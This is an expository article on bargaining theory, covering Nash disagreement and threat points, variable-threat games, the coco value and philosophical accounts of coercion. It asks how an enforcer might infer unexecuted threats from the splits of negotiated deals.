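# Inferring unexecuted threats from bargaining outcomes

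## What is a disagreement point, and how can an unexecuted threat change a deal?

Bargaining theory, a part of economics and game theory, studies parties who would all gain from an agreement but want different ones. Standard cases include wage talks, house sales, tariff treaties and the division of housework in a marriage. The theory tries to predict who will get what. Each side compares an offer with what it would have without a deal, so in most of the theory's models the prediction depends heavily on what would happen if the talks failed, even though they usually don't. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the two sides expect if they fail to agree.

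A party that can threaten to make failed talks worse for the other side can often get a better deal, and if the threat works, the talks succeed and the harm never occurs. White (2015), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, starts with an example in which Green tells Brown to stay out of Malibu "or you'll be sorry", and Brown, who has every reason to believe the threat, stays out. Most people would think that Green has done something wrong, but Green has not touched Brown, and White asks what Green has done so far that anyone could object to. People who police coercion face a more practical version of this problem, since there is no injury to examine. If Green and Brown had been dividing a sum of money, the threat might have changed how they divided it, and an outsider could try to infer the threat from the division.

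### The bargaining problem

*A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) describes a seller, Aruna, who will sell her house for anything above £50,000, and a buyer, Mohan, who will pay up to £70,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they both want to trade, but they have opposed interests over the price. The price determines how they divide the £20,000 between their two limits, which economists call the surplus.

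*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) introduced the standard model of such situations. In it, a bargaining problem consists of a disagreement point and a set of feasible payoff pairs, one for each agreement the parties could make. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that express how much each party wants an outcome. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) illustrates this with a country negotiating to join the European Union. Each agreement is accession at some tariff rate on imports from the Union, and disagreement means the old tariff and no accession. Kıbrıs also points out that either side can bring about disagreement alone by refusing, while an agreement needs the consent of both, an asymmetry that matters a good deal for threats.

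In his 1950 model, Nash idealised the two bargainers as highly rational, equally skilled and fully informed about each other's tastes. He also assumed that neither could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so the model has no threats. If talks fail, both parties are left as they were before, and Nash accordingly gave that outcome a utility of zero for each.

### The Nash solution and the division of money

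Nash did not try to describe the haggling. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable prediction should meet and looked for a rule that meets them. In the names Kıbrıs uses, there are four:

- Pareto optimality: the parties do not settle on an agreement if another one would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both sides get the same payoff.
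- Scale invariance: the agreement does not depend on the units or the zero point in which anyone measures a party's utility.
- Contraction independence: if some agreements drop off the table and the one the parties would have chosen is still there, they still choose it.

Exactly one rule, the Nash solution, satisfies all four. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

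The proof uses scale invariance to choose units so that disagreement is (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is (1, 1). No feasible pair can then add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between that pair and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, the maximum. So the feasible set fits inside a larger, symmetric region whose edge is the line where the payoffs add up to 2. In that region, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1). Cutting the region back to the real feasible set removes only agreements that nobody chose, so by contraction independence (1, 1) is still the answer. Contraction independence is the disputed condition, and Kıbrıs notes that the dispute led to a rival rule from Kalai and Smorodinsky.

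When the parties are dividing money, the solution reduces to a line of arithmetic. Let y be the sum, let A's share be x, and let dA and dB be what A and B would have if talks failed. Suppose also that each party values money in proportion to its amount, which Nash thought a fair approximation over a limited range. A's gain from agreeing is x − dA and B's is y − x − dB. These two gains add up to y − dA − dB whatever x is, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

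x = (y + dA − dB) / 2

with the remainder, (y + dB − dA) / 2, going to B. Put differently, each side first gets its disagreement payoff and the two then halve whatever is left, so that both make the same money profit on the deal. For Aruna and Mohan this means a price of £60,000, which is also Muthoo's prediction for two equally impatient people.

Only the difference between dA and dB affects the shares. Lowering B's disagreement payoff by one unit raises A's share by half a unit, as does raising A's own disagreement payoff by one unit.

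### A threat that moves the split from 50/50 to 70/30

Suppose A and B have 100 to divide. If talks fail, each gets nothing, so the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the formula gives 50 each.

Now suppose that before the talks begin, A makes a binding commitment to take an action if they fail, and that this action would lower A's payoff by 5 and B's by 45. The disagreement point becomes (−5, −45). A's share is now (100 − 5 + 45) / 2, or 70, and B's is 30. Because the parties agree, A never takes the action, but B still gets 20 less than it would have without the commitment. A disagreement point that the parties have shaped by committing to harmful actions in case talks fail is a threat point, and A's commitment is an unexecuted threat.

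A threat changes the split only if it would hurt one party more than the other. An action that would hurt both by 45 leaves the split at 50/50. In the example, the loss of 45 that B would suffer raises A's share by 22.5, and the loss of 5 that A would suffer lowers it by 2.5. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cover how a party chooses its most profitable threat.

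The second deal is as even as the first by the model's own measure, since agreement is now worth 150 more to the pair than disagreement and each of them gains 75 by signing. Kıbrıs notes that Nash's framework treats two negotiations with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point as the same problem, however different they are physically, and that critics have objected to this. The objection has some force here, because a storm that would ruin B's crop if the talks dragged on could produce the same (−5, −45) as A's commitment, and the model would predict the same 70/30 split.

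The threat changes the deal only if B believes A is committed to it. Once talks have failed, carrying it out leaves A 5 worse off and brings nothing in return. If B expects A to back down, the disagreement point is still (0, 0) and the split goes back to 50/50. Commitment is central to Schelling's (1956) *An Essay on Bargaining*. The threatener never wants to act, but has a reason to become bound to act, "because the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". Schelling lists several ways to become bound, including staking one's reputation, signing a contract with a third party, and handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. He adds that the more certain the threatener would be to act if talks failed, the less likely the act is to happen. This makes evidence harder to find, because the most credible threats are the least likely to leave visible damage.

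An example from Muthoo shows how much the effect of a threat depends on commitment. Jake steals a million dollars, a corruptible policeman catches him, and they bargain over a bribe. Muthoo's answer is half a million, however heavy the legal penalty, because the policeman gets nothing by reporting Jake, and Jake knows the threat is empty. If the policeman could bind himself to report Jake unless they reach a deal, the penalty would affect the bribe. With a penalty equivalent to $400,000 on top of losing the stolen money, the disagreement point is (0, −400,000) for the policeman and Jake respectively, and the formula gives a bribe of $700,000.

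### What an enforcer would need

An enforcer with a mandate to detect and deter coercive threats between other parties may have to decide whether a threat influenced a deal without having heard the talks. If it knows only that A got 70 and B got 30, it can't tell, because the split alone is not evidence of a threat. It also needs a reference disagreement point, a model that predicts splits from disagreement points, and a way to run that model backwards, from the split to the disagreement point.

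The reference disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the enforcer assumes would result from failed talks if nobody coerced anybody. In the example it is (0, 0). The reference split is the agreement that the model predicts from that point, here 50/50. A party's excess is the amount by which its share exceeds its share in the reference split, so A's excess is 20. This figure depends on the reference point. If failed talks would have left A with 20 and B with nothing even without a threat, the reference split would be 60/40 and A's excess only 10. Theory does not settle which reference point to use. *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, a set of lecture notes by Narahari (2012), gives several candidates for the disagreement point. One is the payoff each party can guarantee itself when the other is trying to hurt it as much as possible, which would be an odd choice for a baseline meant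 to exclude coercion.

The Nash solution is the natural first choice for the model, and it has support beyond its axioms. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analysed two models in which the parties take turns making offers. In one, the parties want to settle because they prefer an earlier agreement to a later one, and in the other, because the talks might break down. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the outcome in both models approaches the Nash solution. This result concerns idealised bargainers and does not show that real ones behave this way.

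An enforcer using a different model would get different numbers. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. If neither party can be made to pay in money of its own, so that shares stay between 0 and 100, the threat point (−5, −45) leads to a 58/42 split under that rule. The same threat then produces an excess of 8 instead of 20. Kıbrıs also describes a weighted version of Nash's rule that drops the symmetry condition and gives each party a bargaining weight, which is the share of the joint gain it captures for reasons other than the disagreement point. With a weight of 0.7 for A, the split is 70/30 at (0, 0) without any threat.

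A more basic worry is that the formula assumes the two sides keep bargaining over the whole sum after A makes the commitment. Schelling's negotiators often commit to a final demand instead. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. The seller can then only accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer gets a lopsided deal by making a commitment, without threatening to damage anything, and an enforcer who relied on Nash's formula would look for a harmful threat that was never made.

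If the model is right, simple algebra recovers the difference between the two sides' disagreement payoffs from the deal. Substituting 70 for x and 100 for y in the formula gives dA − dB = 40. The difference is zero at the reference point (0, 0), so the talks must have taken place under a disagreement point that favoured A by 40, twice the excess. The pair (−5, −45) fits, as does (0, −40), a threat that A could carry out without ending up worse off than at the reference point. However, (40, 0) also fits, and under it B would be no worse off than at the reference point if the talks failed.

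### How a threat differs from an outside option and an inside option

A pair like (40, 0) can describe a party who simply needs the deal less. Bargaining theorists distinguish two possible reasons for this. An outside option is what a party can get by leaving the talks for good and dealing elsewhere. For Aruna, it would be a fixed offer on the house from another buyer. An inside option is what a party receives while the talks continue without agreement. For Aruna, it is the daily benefit of living in the house until she sells it. In Muthoo's other example, a married couple, the outside options are what each spouse would have after a divorce, and the inside options are what each gets from staying married without much cooperation.

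A threat by A lowers what B would have if talks failed. Carrying it out would usually hurt A too, and A would rather not have to. An outside option benefits the party that holds it, who would willingly take it if the terms were good enough. It need not leave anyone else worse off than if the two parties had never met. An inside option also benefits its holder, but only while the disagreement lasts, by making that party less eager to settle.

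Inside and outside options also affect a bargain differently. The larger Aruna's inside option, the stronger her bargaining position. In Muthoo's account, an outside offer of £59,000 does not help her, because Mohan is already willing to pay £60,000 and knows that she would not leave for less. An offer of £65,000 would force him to match it. Economists have often ignored this difference and used outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, a practice that *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) calls naive. In its experiment, the prediction that an outside option matters only if its holder would really leave performed well against the conventional one.

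The boundaries are harder to draw in practice than in the definitions. Muthoo's uncooperative marriage includes constant fights, refused chores and "making life difficult for each other", and the spouse who suffers less from this has the larger inside option and gets the better terms. Whether that spouse is coercing the other or is just less bothered by the conflict depends on who starts the fights and why. Schelling, writing about commitments in general, thought that an observer can seldom tell with confidence whether someone is using a tactic by calculation, instinct or accident, even when the tactic is in plain view. The problem is harder for an enforcer who sees only the final split and not the tactic.

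## How do bargainers choose their threats?

In the example that ended in a 70/30 split, A had one threat to make and B had none. More often, each side can harm the other in several ways, which differ in how much they hurt the victim and the side that acts. Nash's 1953 paper models how each side chooses which harm to threaten. An enforcer can use the model to work out which threats a rational party would make, and so which disagreement points could plausibly have led to a deal.

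### Nash's two-stage game

In the variable-threat bargaining model, each party first commits to a threat, which is what it will do if talks fail, without knowing the other's threat. The two threats together determine what each party would get if talks failed, and that pair of payoffs becomes the disagreement point. The parties then bargain from that point and get what the Nash solution gives them. Each party can foresee this result, so it judges a threat only by the deal the threat would lead to.

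Nash could have justified the second stage by axioms alone, but in a 1950 version of the work for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, he announces two derivations. In the second, he models the negotiation itself as a game. Both parties simultaneously name the payoff they want. If the demands are compatible, they get them, and otherwise they carry out their threats. This game has too many equilibria, meaning pairs of demands that neither party could improve on by changing only its own. If B demands 40 out of 100, A can do no better than demand 60, and the same holds for almost any other division. Nash therefore made the limit of what is feasible uncertain, so that demands close to it might or might not succeed. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria converge on the Nash solution.

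*Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) restates Nash's result that the two-stage game has an equilibrium and that all its equilibria give the parties the same payoffs. This holds because the second stage always ends in an efficient agreement, so a threat that improves the deal for A must worsen it for B. The parties' interests are therefore completely opposed when they choose threats, even though they later cooperate.

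### The difference game

If the parties can pay each other money and value it in proportion to its amount, the first stage becomes simple. A's share is (y + dA − dB) / 2, and no threat changes y, the sum they will divide. So A wants the threat that makes dA − dB as large as possible, and B wants the one that makes it as small as possible. That is a zero-sum game over a single number. By von Neumann's minimax theorem it has a value v: A has a threat that keeps the difference at v or higher whatever B does, and B has one that keeps it at v or lower. The split is then

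A gets (y + v) / 2 and B gets (y − v) / 2.

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, credit this short form of Nash's solution to the game theorist Lloyd Shapley.

A threat is therefore worth half its net harm, which is the loss it would inflict on the other side minus the loss to the side making it. A threat that would make A lose 10 and B lose 40 is worth 15 to A. One that would make A lose 60 and B lose 80 is far more destructive but worth only 10, so a rational coercer who had both would choose the milder one.

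Sometimes a bargainer's best threat is to choose a target at random. Suppose A can attack one of B's two warehouses without losing anything itself, and B can guard only one. B loses 40 if A attacks the unguarded warehouse and nothing otherwise. If B could predict the target, the threat would be worthless, so A does best to commit to picking a warehouse at random. If the two sides would otherwise be level, this gives v = 20 and a 60/40 split of 100 in A's favor.

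### A sabotage game

Now let both sides make threats. A and B have 100 to divide. If talks fail peacefully, each has 20. A can commit to sabotage that would cost A 10 and B 40, and B can commit to sabotage that would cost B 15 and A 25. The four combinations are:

| Who commits to sabotage | Disagreement point (A, B) | dA − dB | Split (A/B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (20, 20) | 0 | 50/50 |
| A only | (10, −20) | 30 | 65/35 |
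| B only | (−5, 5) | −10 | 45/55 |
| Both | (−15, −35) | 20 | 60/40 |

A's threat raises the difference by 30 and B's lowers it by 10, regardless of what the other does. Both therefore threaten, v is 20, and they settle at 60/40. Neither sabotages anything, but a breakdown would now give them a combined payoff of −50, rather than the 40 they would have had without threats.

If we take (20, 20) as the reference disagreement point, though other choices are possible, A's excess is 10, half the gap between the net harms of the two threats (30 and 10). We can infer little from this excess about how harmful either threat is, and it gives us no reason to suspect that B made one, since B ended up below the reference split. B's threat was defensive in effect, because without it B would have got only 35.

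If B had the same means of sabotage as A, carrying out either threat would reduce the payoff of the party who made it by 10 and the target's by 40. The threat point would be (−30, −30), the worst for the pair so far, and the split would be 50/50. An enforcer who looked only for lopsided deals would miss this one, and parties who wanted to hide their threats could take advantage of that.

An even split can also result from a single threat. In an example from Kohlberg and Neyman, player 1 can either carry on as normal or shut everything down, which leaves both players with nothing. If player 1 carries on, player 2 chooses between payoffs of (1, 5) and (2, 4), and takes the first. Together they can earn at most 6. When player 1 commits to a shutdown if talks fail, the disagreement point is (0, 0) and they share the 6 equally, so player 2 hands over 2. An outsider who saw each player with 3 would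 probably think the arrangement fair.

Kohlberg and Neyman then change the example so that the shutdown lowers player 1's payoff by an extra 1 whenever player 2 plays its usual choice. The split moves to 2.5 for player 1 and 3.5 for player 2. The minimum payoffs that the players can guarantee themselves are still 1 and 0, because player 1 can always avoid the extra loss by carrying on. A method based on those minimums therefore gives the same answer in both versions, which is a reason to look at payoff differences instead.

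People who carry out a threat may be punished for it. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, an earlier version of the same work, include expected fines and prison terms in what "spoilers", people whose position lets them inflict losses on others, lose by carrying out a threat. In one example, a large number of people need a regulator's approval before any of them can produce anything. The regulator's power to refuse is worth about a quarter of total output, but only about a sixteenth if the regulator expects a punishment equal to half of the output that a refusal would destroy.

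In the sabotage game, a fine of 20 on A for actual sabotage would reduce the net harm of A's threat to 10, the same as B's, and bring the split back to 50/50. A would never actually pay the fine. The enforcer would only need to be ready to punish sabotage, which is easier to detect than a threat. But the fine has to be tailored to the game. If it were above 30 and applied to A alone, A would give up its threat, B would keep its own, and the split would be 55 to 45 in B's favor.

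### The coco value

Nash, Raiffa and Selten each proposed a solution for games of this kind. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, point out that the three proposals coincide once the players can make side payments. The shared solution is known as the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive", because they compute it by splitting the table of payoffs into a cooperative game and a competitive one. In the cooperative game, both players receive the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same outcome. In the competitive game, each player receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The coco value is the highest payoff in the cooperative game plus the minimax value of the competitive game. In the sabotage game, cooperation gives each player 50, and competition adds 10 for one player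 and subtracts 10 for the other, which again makes 60/40.

In their example, two hot-dog vendors choose each day between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and if they pick the same place they split the customers equally. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, where the first earns $300 and the second $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. The cooperative part gives each vendor half of that, $340, and the competitive part adds $100 for the first and subtracts $100 for the second. The first therefore ends up with $440 and the second with $240, made up of $80 earned at the airport and $160 from the first vendor for staying there.

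The second vendor's threat in this story is to sell hot dogs at the beach. The vendor would do this anyway without a deal, and few people would call it coercion. The formula treats it the same as sabotage, so v measures the strength of each side's position if talks fail, whatever the source of that strength. An enforcer needs another basis for distinguishing competition from coercion.

One of the axioms that uniquely determine the coco value requires that giving a player an additional strategy never lowers that player's payoff. Gaining a new way to do harm therefore never leaves a player worse off, ignoring the cost of acquiring it. Kalai and Kalai defend the axiom as a way for an arbitrator to avoid punishing players who reveal more options, but this defense seems more appealing when the options are productive than when they are harmful.

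The claim also covers only players who can make binding agreements with side payments and who value money in proportion to its amount. Without side payments, different bargaining solutions can give different results from the same threats. Under the Nash solution, the vendors toss a coin each day for the beach and receive $420 and $140 on average.

### The same formula in trade disputes

Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, applies the idea to a country that threatens a trade crisis to win a concession from another. The crisis would cost the defender L1 and the coercer L2, where the losses reflect the political pressure from shortages and lost export markets. The Nash solution then gives a concession of

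(L1 − L2) / 2.

If the coercer threatens a crisis that would lower the defender's payoff by 40 and its own by 10, it wins a concession of 15, the same as A's gain in the sabotage game when only A can threaten. If two countries depend on each other equally, neither can win a concession from the other, however bad the crisis would be.

Kranz also allows for a social norm against giving in. The stronger the norm, the further supplies can fall before shortages put the defender's leaders under pressure, which reduces L1. Two countries with the same trade figures could therefore make very different concessions, and an enforcer without a measure of the norm would misjudge at least one of them. The disagreement point is the crisis, and the model does not cover whether the coercer would go ahead with it despite losing L2.

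### Would anyone carry out the threat?

That question is also the weak point of the two-stage game. The threats in the sabotage game, like the threat behind the 70/30 split, count only if the parties are bound to them. Without commitment, the split goes back to 50/50. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg (1968) describes making the threat plausible as the threatener's main problem. Kohlberg and Neyman accept that a purely competitive analysis would dismiss player 1's threat of a shutdown as not credible, but they hold, more as an assumption than an argument, that nobody can ignore it in a cooperative process.

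One way to test the assumption that parties commit to their threats is to let them decide whether to commit. Mao (1993), in *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining*, tries three versions of this. With two players, all three give essentially Nash's result, so rational bargainers who can commit would choose to. With three players, some may prefer not to commit in two of the versions.

This still assumes that bargainers can commit to their threats, and that the bargaining afterwards follows Nash's solution. Bolt and Houba (1998), in *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, instead model this bargaining as alternating offers with a risk that the talks break down. They analyse the game with and without commitment to the threats. In both versions, the results differ from those of the standard models. They recover the standard results only by adding assumptions, which they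 conclude were implicit in those models. An enforcer who uses the formula also relies on these assumptions.

In other models, the parties cannot commit to threats in advance but can hurt each other while they talk, as in a strike. Houba and Wen (2007), in *Extreme Equilibria in a General Negotiation Model*, study talks in which, after each rejected offer, both sides choose how to act until the next one. Harmful actions can be credible without a binding promise if a party that backs down expects worse terms later. Suppose A values each period at 95% of the one before and would save 10 by skipping one round of sabotage. A would still carry out the sabotage if it expected skipping it to lose it as little as 0.53 in every later period.

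The parties can also expect no sabotage at all, which is an equilibrium because neither gains from hurting the other if it changes nothing later. Such models generally have many equilibria, even when both sides know everything about each other, and some involve long delays or no agreement. Two pairs of bargainers with identical means of harm could therefore reach quite different deals, and an enforcer could not use the theory to predict which.

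### Reputation in place of commitment

In Abreu and Pearce's model, too, the parties act and collect payoffs while they bargain, until they sign an enforceable contract. The model restores a single prediction by giving each party a slight chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed plan. In the simplest case, this type makes the same demand and takes the same action every period, and never accepts less. A rational party starts by imitating such a type, and the talks become a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to stop imitating.

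While they wait, each side gives in at a rate that keeps the other just willing to hold out. A's rate is

r × (what A offers B − dB) / (what B demands − what A offers B)

where r is the interest rate and dB is what B gets while waiting. The numerator is what B loses by holding out, and the denominator is what B gains if A gives in. B's rate has the same form. The side with the higher rate has the advantage, which may seem backwards. But if a pretender would probably have given in by now, someone who is still holding out is probably not pretending, so a high rate builds a reputation for stubbornness quickly. The other side can only keep up by conceding at the very start with some probability. When stubborn types are very rare to begin with, this probability is close to 1.

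The sabotage game illustrates this if its numbers are payoffs per period. Suppose A demands 60, B demands 50, and both sabotage while they wait. B loses 75 a period by refusing A's offer of 40 and would gain 10 a period if A gave in, so A's rate is 7.5r. A loses 65 a period by refusing B's offer of 50 and would also gain 10, so B's rate is 6.5r. B gives in because its rate is lower. If A instead demands 70 and B demands 40, the rates are reversed and A gives in. If the demands are 60 and 50 but only B sabotages, A's rate falls to 3.5r and B's to 5.5r, so A gives in.

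Abreu and Pearce prove that as the chance of stubborn types goes to zero, the payoffs approach those of Nash's two-stage game. The result holds even when the stubborn types follow complicated plans that respond to what the other side does. It requires that one of the possible types on each side demands exactly Nash's share and carries out Nash's threat until the other side accepts. It also requires enforceable contracts, because without them there are again many equilibria.

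Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, support the same solution with a different argument, which formalises a suggestion Nash made about choosing among equilibria but did not pursue. They extend it to repeated games with contracts, where they consider enforcing threats "much less problematic" than in Nash's one-shot game.

These results make the variable-threat formula more believable as a description of long relationships than of single deals between strangers. They also imply that enforcement is harder. Several of Schelling's ways to bind oneself to a threat, such as a contract with a third party, could leave a record, but in the reputational model a coercer needs only a slight chance of being unreasonable, which need not leave one.

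### Destroying part of what is at stake

The threats discussed so far reduce what the parties get without an agreement. In *Bargaining and Destructive Power*, Dasgupta and Maskin (2007) consider bargainers who destroy some of the possible agreements during the talks. For example, a terrorist might kill a hostage when the deadline passes, or a union might stop maintaining the firm's machinery during pay talks. Dasgupta and Maskin assume that the payoffs from permanent failure stay the same throughout, which they describe as in a sense the opposite of Nash's assumption.

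In one model, the parties take turns removing a small portion of the feasible agreements, up to a fixed size, and proposing one of those that remain. It is most useful to remove the agreements the other side likes best. Both parties can work out where a long exchange would end, so they agree on that outcome in the first round, after at most one small removal. If they have equal power to remove agreements, they settle on the efficient agreement on the line from the status quo that divides the feasible set into two equal areas. This generally differs from the Nash solution, but both give a 50/50 split when the parties are dividing a sum of money and neither gets anything if talks fail.

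Unequal power to destroy outcomes changes the split. With 100 to divide, the feasible set is a triangle, counting outcomes in which the parties waste some of the money. For the parties to settle at 60/40, A must be able to cut off the corner where B gets more than 40, and B the corner where A gets more than 60. These corners have areas of 1,800 and 800, so the parties reach 60/40 if A can destroy 2.25 times as much of the set per turn as B. An enforcer who used Nash's formula to work back from this deal would infer that A's disagreement payoff is 20 higher than B's. In fact, both payoffs are zero throughout, and A's advantage comes entirely from its greater power to destroy outcomes.

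## What counts as a disagreement point free of coercion?

Choosing a reference disagreement point is partly a moral decision. In the sabotage game, where both sides threaten sabotage and settle at 60/40, A's excess is 10, 2.5 or zero depending on the reference point. Recordings of the talks could show what each side threatened, but the enforcer would still have to decide which kinds of pressure a party may fairly use.

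### Reference points in the sabotage game

One candidate is peaceful failure, in which the parties walk away and leave each other alone. Each then gets 20, so the reference split is 50/50. Another is the equilibrium of the game without commitments, in which each side does what is best for itself once the talks have failed, given what the other does. Sabotaging the other side would lower A's own payoff by 10 and B's own payoff by 15 and bring them nothing at that stage, so neither would do it, and the equilibrium is also (20, 20). In other games the two candidates differ. Kalai and Kalai's hot-dog vendors both go to the beach in equilibrium and take each other's customers, and people could disagree about whether that counts as leaving each other alone.

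A more pessimistic candidate is the payoff that each side can guarantee itself. A can guarantee itself −5 by refraining from sabotage, which is its payoff if B attacks, and B can guarantee itself −20 in the same way. The reference split is then 57.5/42.5. No combination of actions in the game produces (−5, −20), because both sides would have to suffer sabotage while neither committed it. This baseline also treats most of A's advantage in destructive power as legitimate, so an enforcer who used it would find little to object to, though still more than if they used the threat point, which would give them no grounds for objection.

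| Reference disagreement point | Payoffs (A, B) | Reference split (A/B) | A's excess at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful failure | (20, 20) | 50/50 | 10 |
| Equilibrium without commitments | (20, 20) | 50/50 | 10 |
| Guaranteed minimums | (−5, −20) | 57.5/42.5 | 2.5 |
| Threat point | (−15, −35) | 60/40 | 0 |

The status quo before the talks is often the easiest point to document, and it is a natural choice when an old agreement stays in force until a new one replaces it. But the old agreement may have resulted from a threat. Suppose A and B had earlier divided 80 under the same threats of sabotage, with A getting 50 and B 30. If that deal continues when new talks over 100 fail, the disagreement point is (50, 30) and the reference split is 60/40. A doesn't need to make another threat, and an enforcer who uses the status quo as the disagreement point will see no excess.

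The philosopher David Gauthier used a different baseline: what each party would have if they had never met. *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016) argues instead for what they would have in the absence of an agreement, and describes the distinction as often "a matter of life and death". An armed robber's victim would have kept both money and life if the two had never met, but will be shot if they fail to agree. The paper is about when it is rational to comply with a deal, and it is rational for the victim to hand over the wallet. But an enforcer who wants to know whether the robber coerced the victim needs something closer to Gauthier's baseline.

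### Nozick on threats and offers

Philosophers have faced the same problem in deciding whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. Most of the modern discussion starts from a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. On his account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* summarises it, P coerces Q out of doing something if P aims to prevent it and tells Q that P will make doing it worse for Q than refraining, and Q believes this and refrains partly for that reason. In a bargain, P aims to prevent Q from rejecting P's terms. These conditions concern what P said and why Q gave way, and an enforcer cannot infer either from a split.

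Threats and offers can have the same wording. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick distinguished them by comparing the proposal with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than that baseline, and an offer otherwise.

The word "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires, and Nozick described a case in which these differ. A slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines differ, Nozick used the one the recipient prefers. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

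An enforcer can establish what usually happens from records of past prices, wages and deliveries. But what usually happens can be a poor guide even without a history of abuse. The handout *Coercion* (2026) gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises prices makes customers worse off than before, but is only making them a poorer offer.

The main objection to Nozick's account is that the baseline depends on the recipient's preferences, which in an enforcement case would be the complainant's. Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the two baselines diverge, and proposed that they should always determine the baseline. But most people would like to be paid for doing nothing, so on Gorr's view an employer who threatens to fire a worker for shirking would seem to be coercing the worker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes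 to Coercion*, Gorr also accepted that Smith coerces Jones if Jones disapproves of Smith's television habits and Smith offers to change them for a fee. By that standard, the second hot-dog vendor, who takes $160 a day to stay away from the beach, is also a coercer.

### Wertheimer and entitlements

Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book on coercion uses an explicitly moral baseline. Under its two-part test, the proposer must threaten to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which often means violating the recipient's rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. The second part excludes trivial threats, and whether it is met depends on what the proposer demands. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example of a threat to trample someone's flowers, which would not entitle the victim to kill a third person.

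The first part of the test gives an enforcer a reference disagreement point, which is what each side would get from failed talks if each respected the other's rights. If neither side in the sabotage game has a right to carry out its sabotage, this point is (20, 20), and at the actual split of 60/40 A has an excess of 10. If B's "sabotage" is a lawful boycott and A's is arson, the reference point is the outcome in which only B acts, (−5, 5). The reference split is then 45/55, and A's excess rises to 15. If A has the boycott and B the arson, the reference point is (10, −20), the reference split is 65/35, and B has an excess of 5. The enforcer would therefore pursue B in the third case and A in the first two, although the actual split and the threatened losses are the same in all three.

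The main objection to Wertheimer's account is that it makes wrongness part of the definition of coercion. People often want to say that an act was wrong because it was coercive, but they can't if they must first show that it was wrong to call it coercive. Kiener reports that critics also find the account at odds with ordinary usage, since a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to be coercing someone legitimately. *Are Markets Coercive?* makes a similar complaint about the libertarian view that voluntary exchange is non-coercive by definition. It also describes a problem with leaving morality out of the definition. On an account it draws from the legal economist Robert Hale, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it.

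The circularity is less of a problem for an enforcer than for a philosopher, because an enforcer can take the parties' rights from the law instead of deriving them from the idea of coercion. Blackmail is a bigger problem. If P threatens to report Q's crimes unless Q pays, P has every right to make the report, so the report belongs in the reference point and P's gain does not show up as excess. Some theorists who favour a moral baseline therefore add that linking a legitimate act to an unrelated demand can be wrong. To apply that rule, an enforcer would have to know what P demanded and threatened.

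### A strike, a stopped delivery and an aid cut

A union that threatens to strike is threatening to depart from the usual course of events, in which staff turn up. Measured against entitlements, the threat is not coercive if workers have a right to withhold their labour, although a threat to wreck the machinery would be. In the equilibrium without commitments, if workers would lose pay by striking and gain nothing except concessions, they would not strike once talks had failed for good. The reference point therefore excludes the strike, and any pay rise won by threatening one counts as excess. An enforcer who relied on this baseline alone would treat ordinary collective bargaining as suspect.

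A supplier who tells a customer that deliveries will stop unless the price goes up also departs from the usual course of events. Whether the customer is entitled to the deliveries depends mainly on whether a contract is still in force. Nozick's rule could make this a threat even after the contract has expired, because the customer would prefer the deliveries to continue. Nozick gave a similar example, in which an addict's regular dealer will supply the drug only if the addict beats somebody up. He counted this as a threat because the addict prefers the usual arrangement, regardless of whether selling drugs is moral.

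An enforcer applying the equilibrium baseline to the supplier would need to know the supplier's alternatives. If another buyer would pay more, the supplier would stop delivering regardless of the effect on the customer, and the higher price reflects an outside option. If stopping would leave the supplier with unsold stock, its only reason to stop would be the effect on the customer.

With aid, the equilibrium baseline and the entitlement baseline usually agree. A donor may refuse to renew aid it has given for many years unless the recipient changes a policy. The recipient seldom has a right to the money, and a donor that gains nothing from giving would stop anyway, so renewal is an offer under both baselines. Under Nozick's rule, the refusal is a threat because the recipient prefers the pattern of aid to continue.

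The right baseline changes if the donor helped create the recipient's need. David Zimmerman imagined an employer who offers destitute islanders a pittance while preventing them from building boats to leave. He argued that the right baseline is what the islanders would have without that interference. A donor that had blocked the recipient's access to other lenders would be in a similar position, so an enforcer would have to look at what the parties did long before the talks began.

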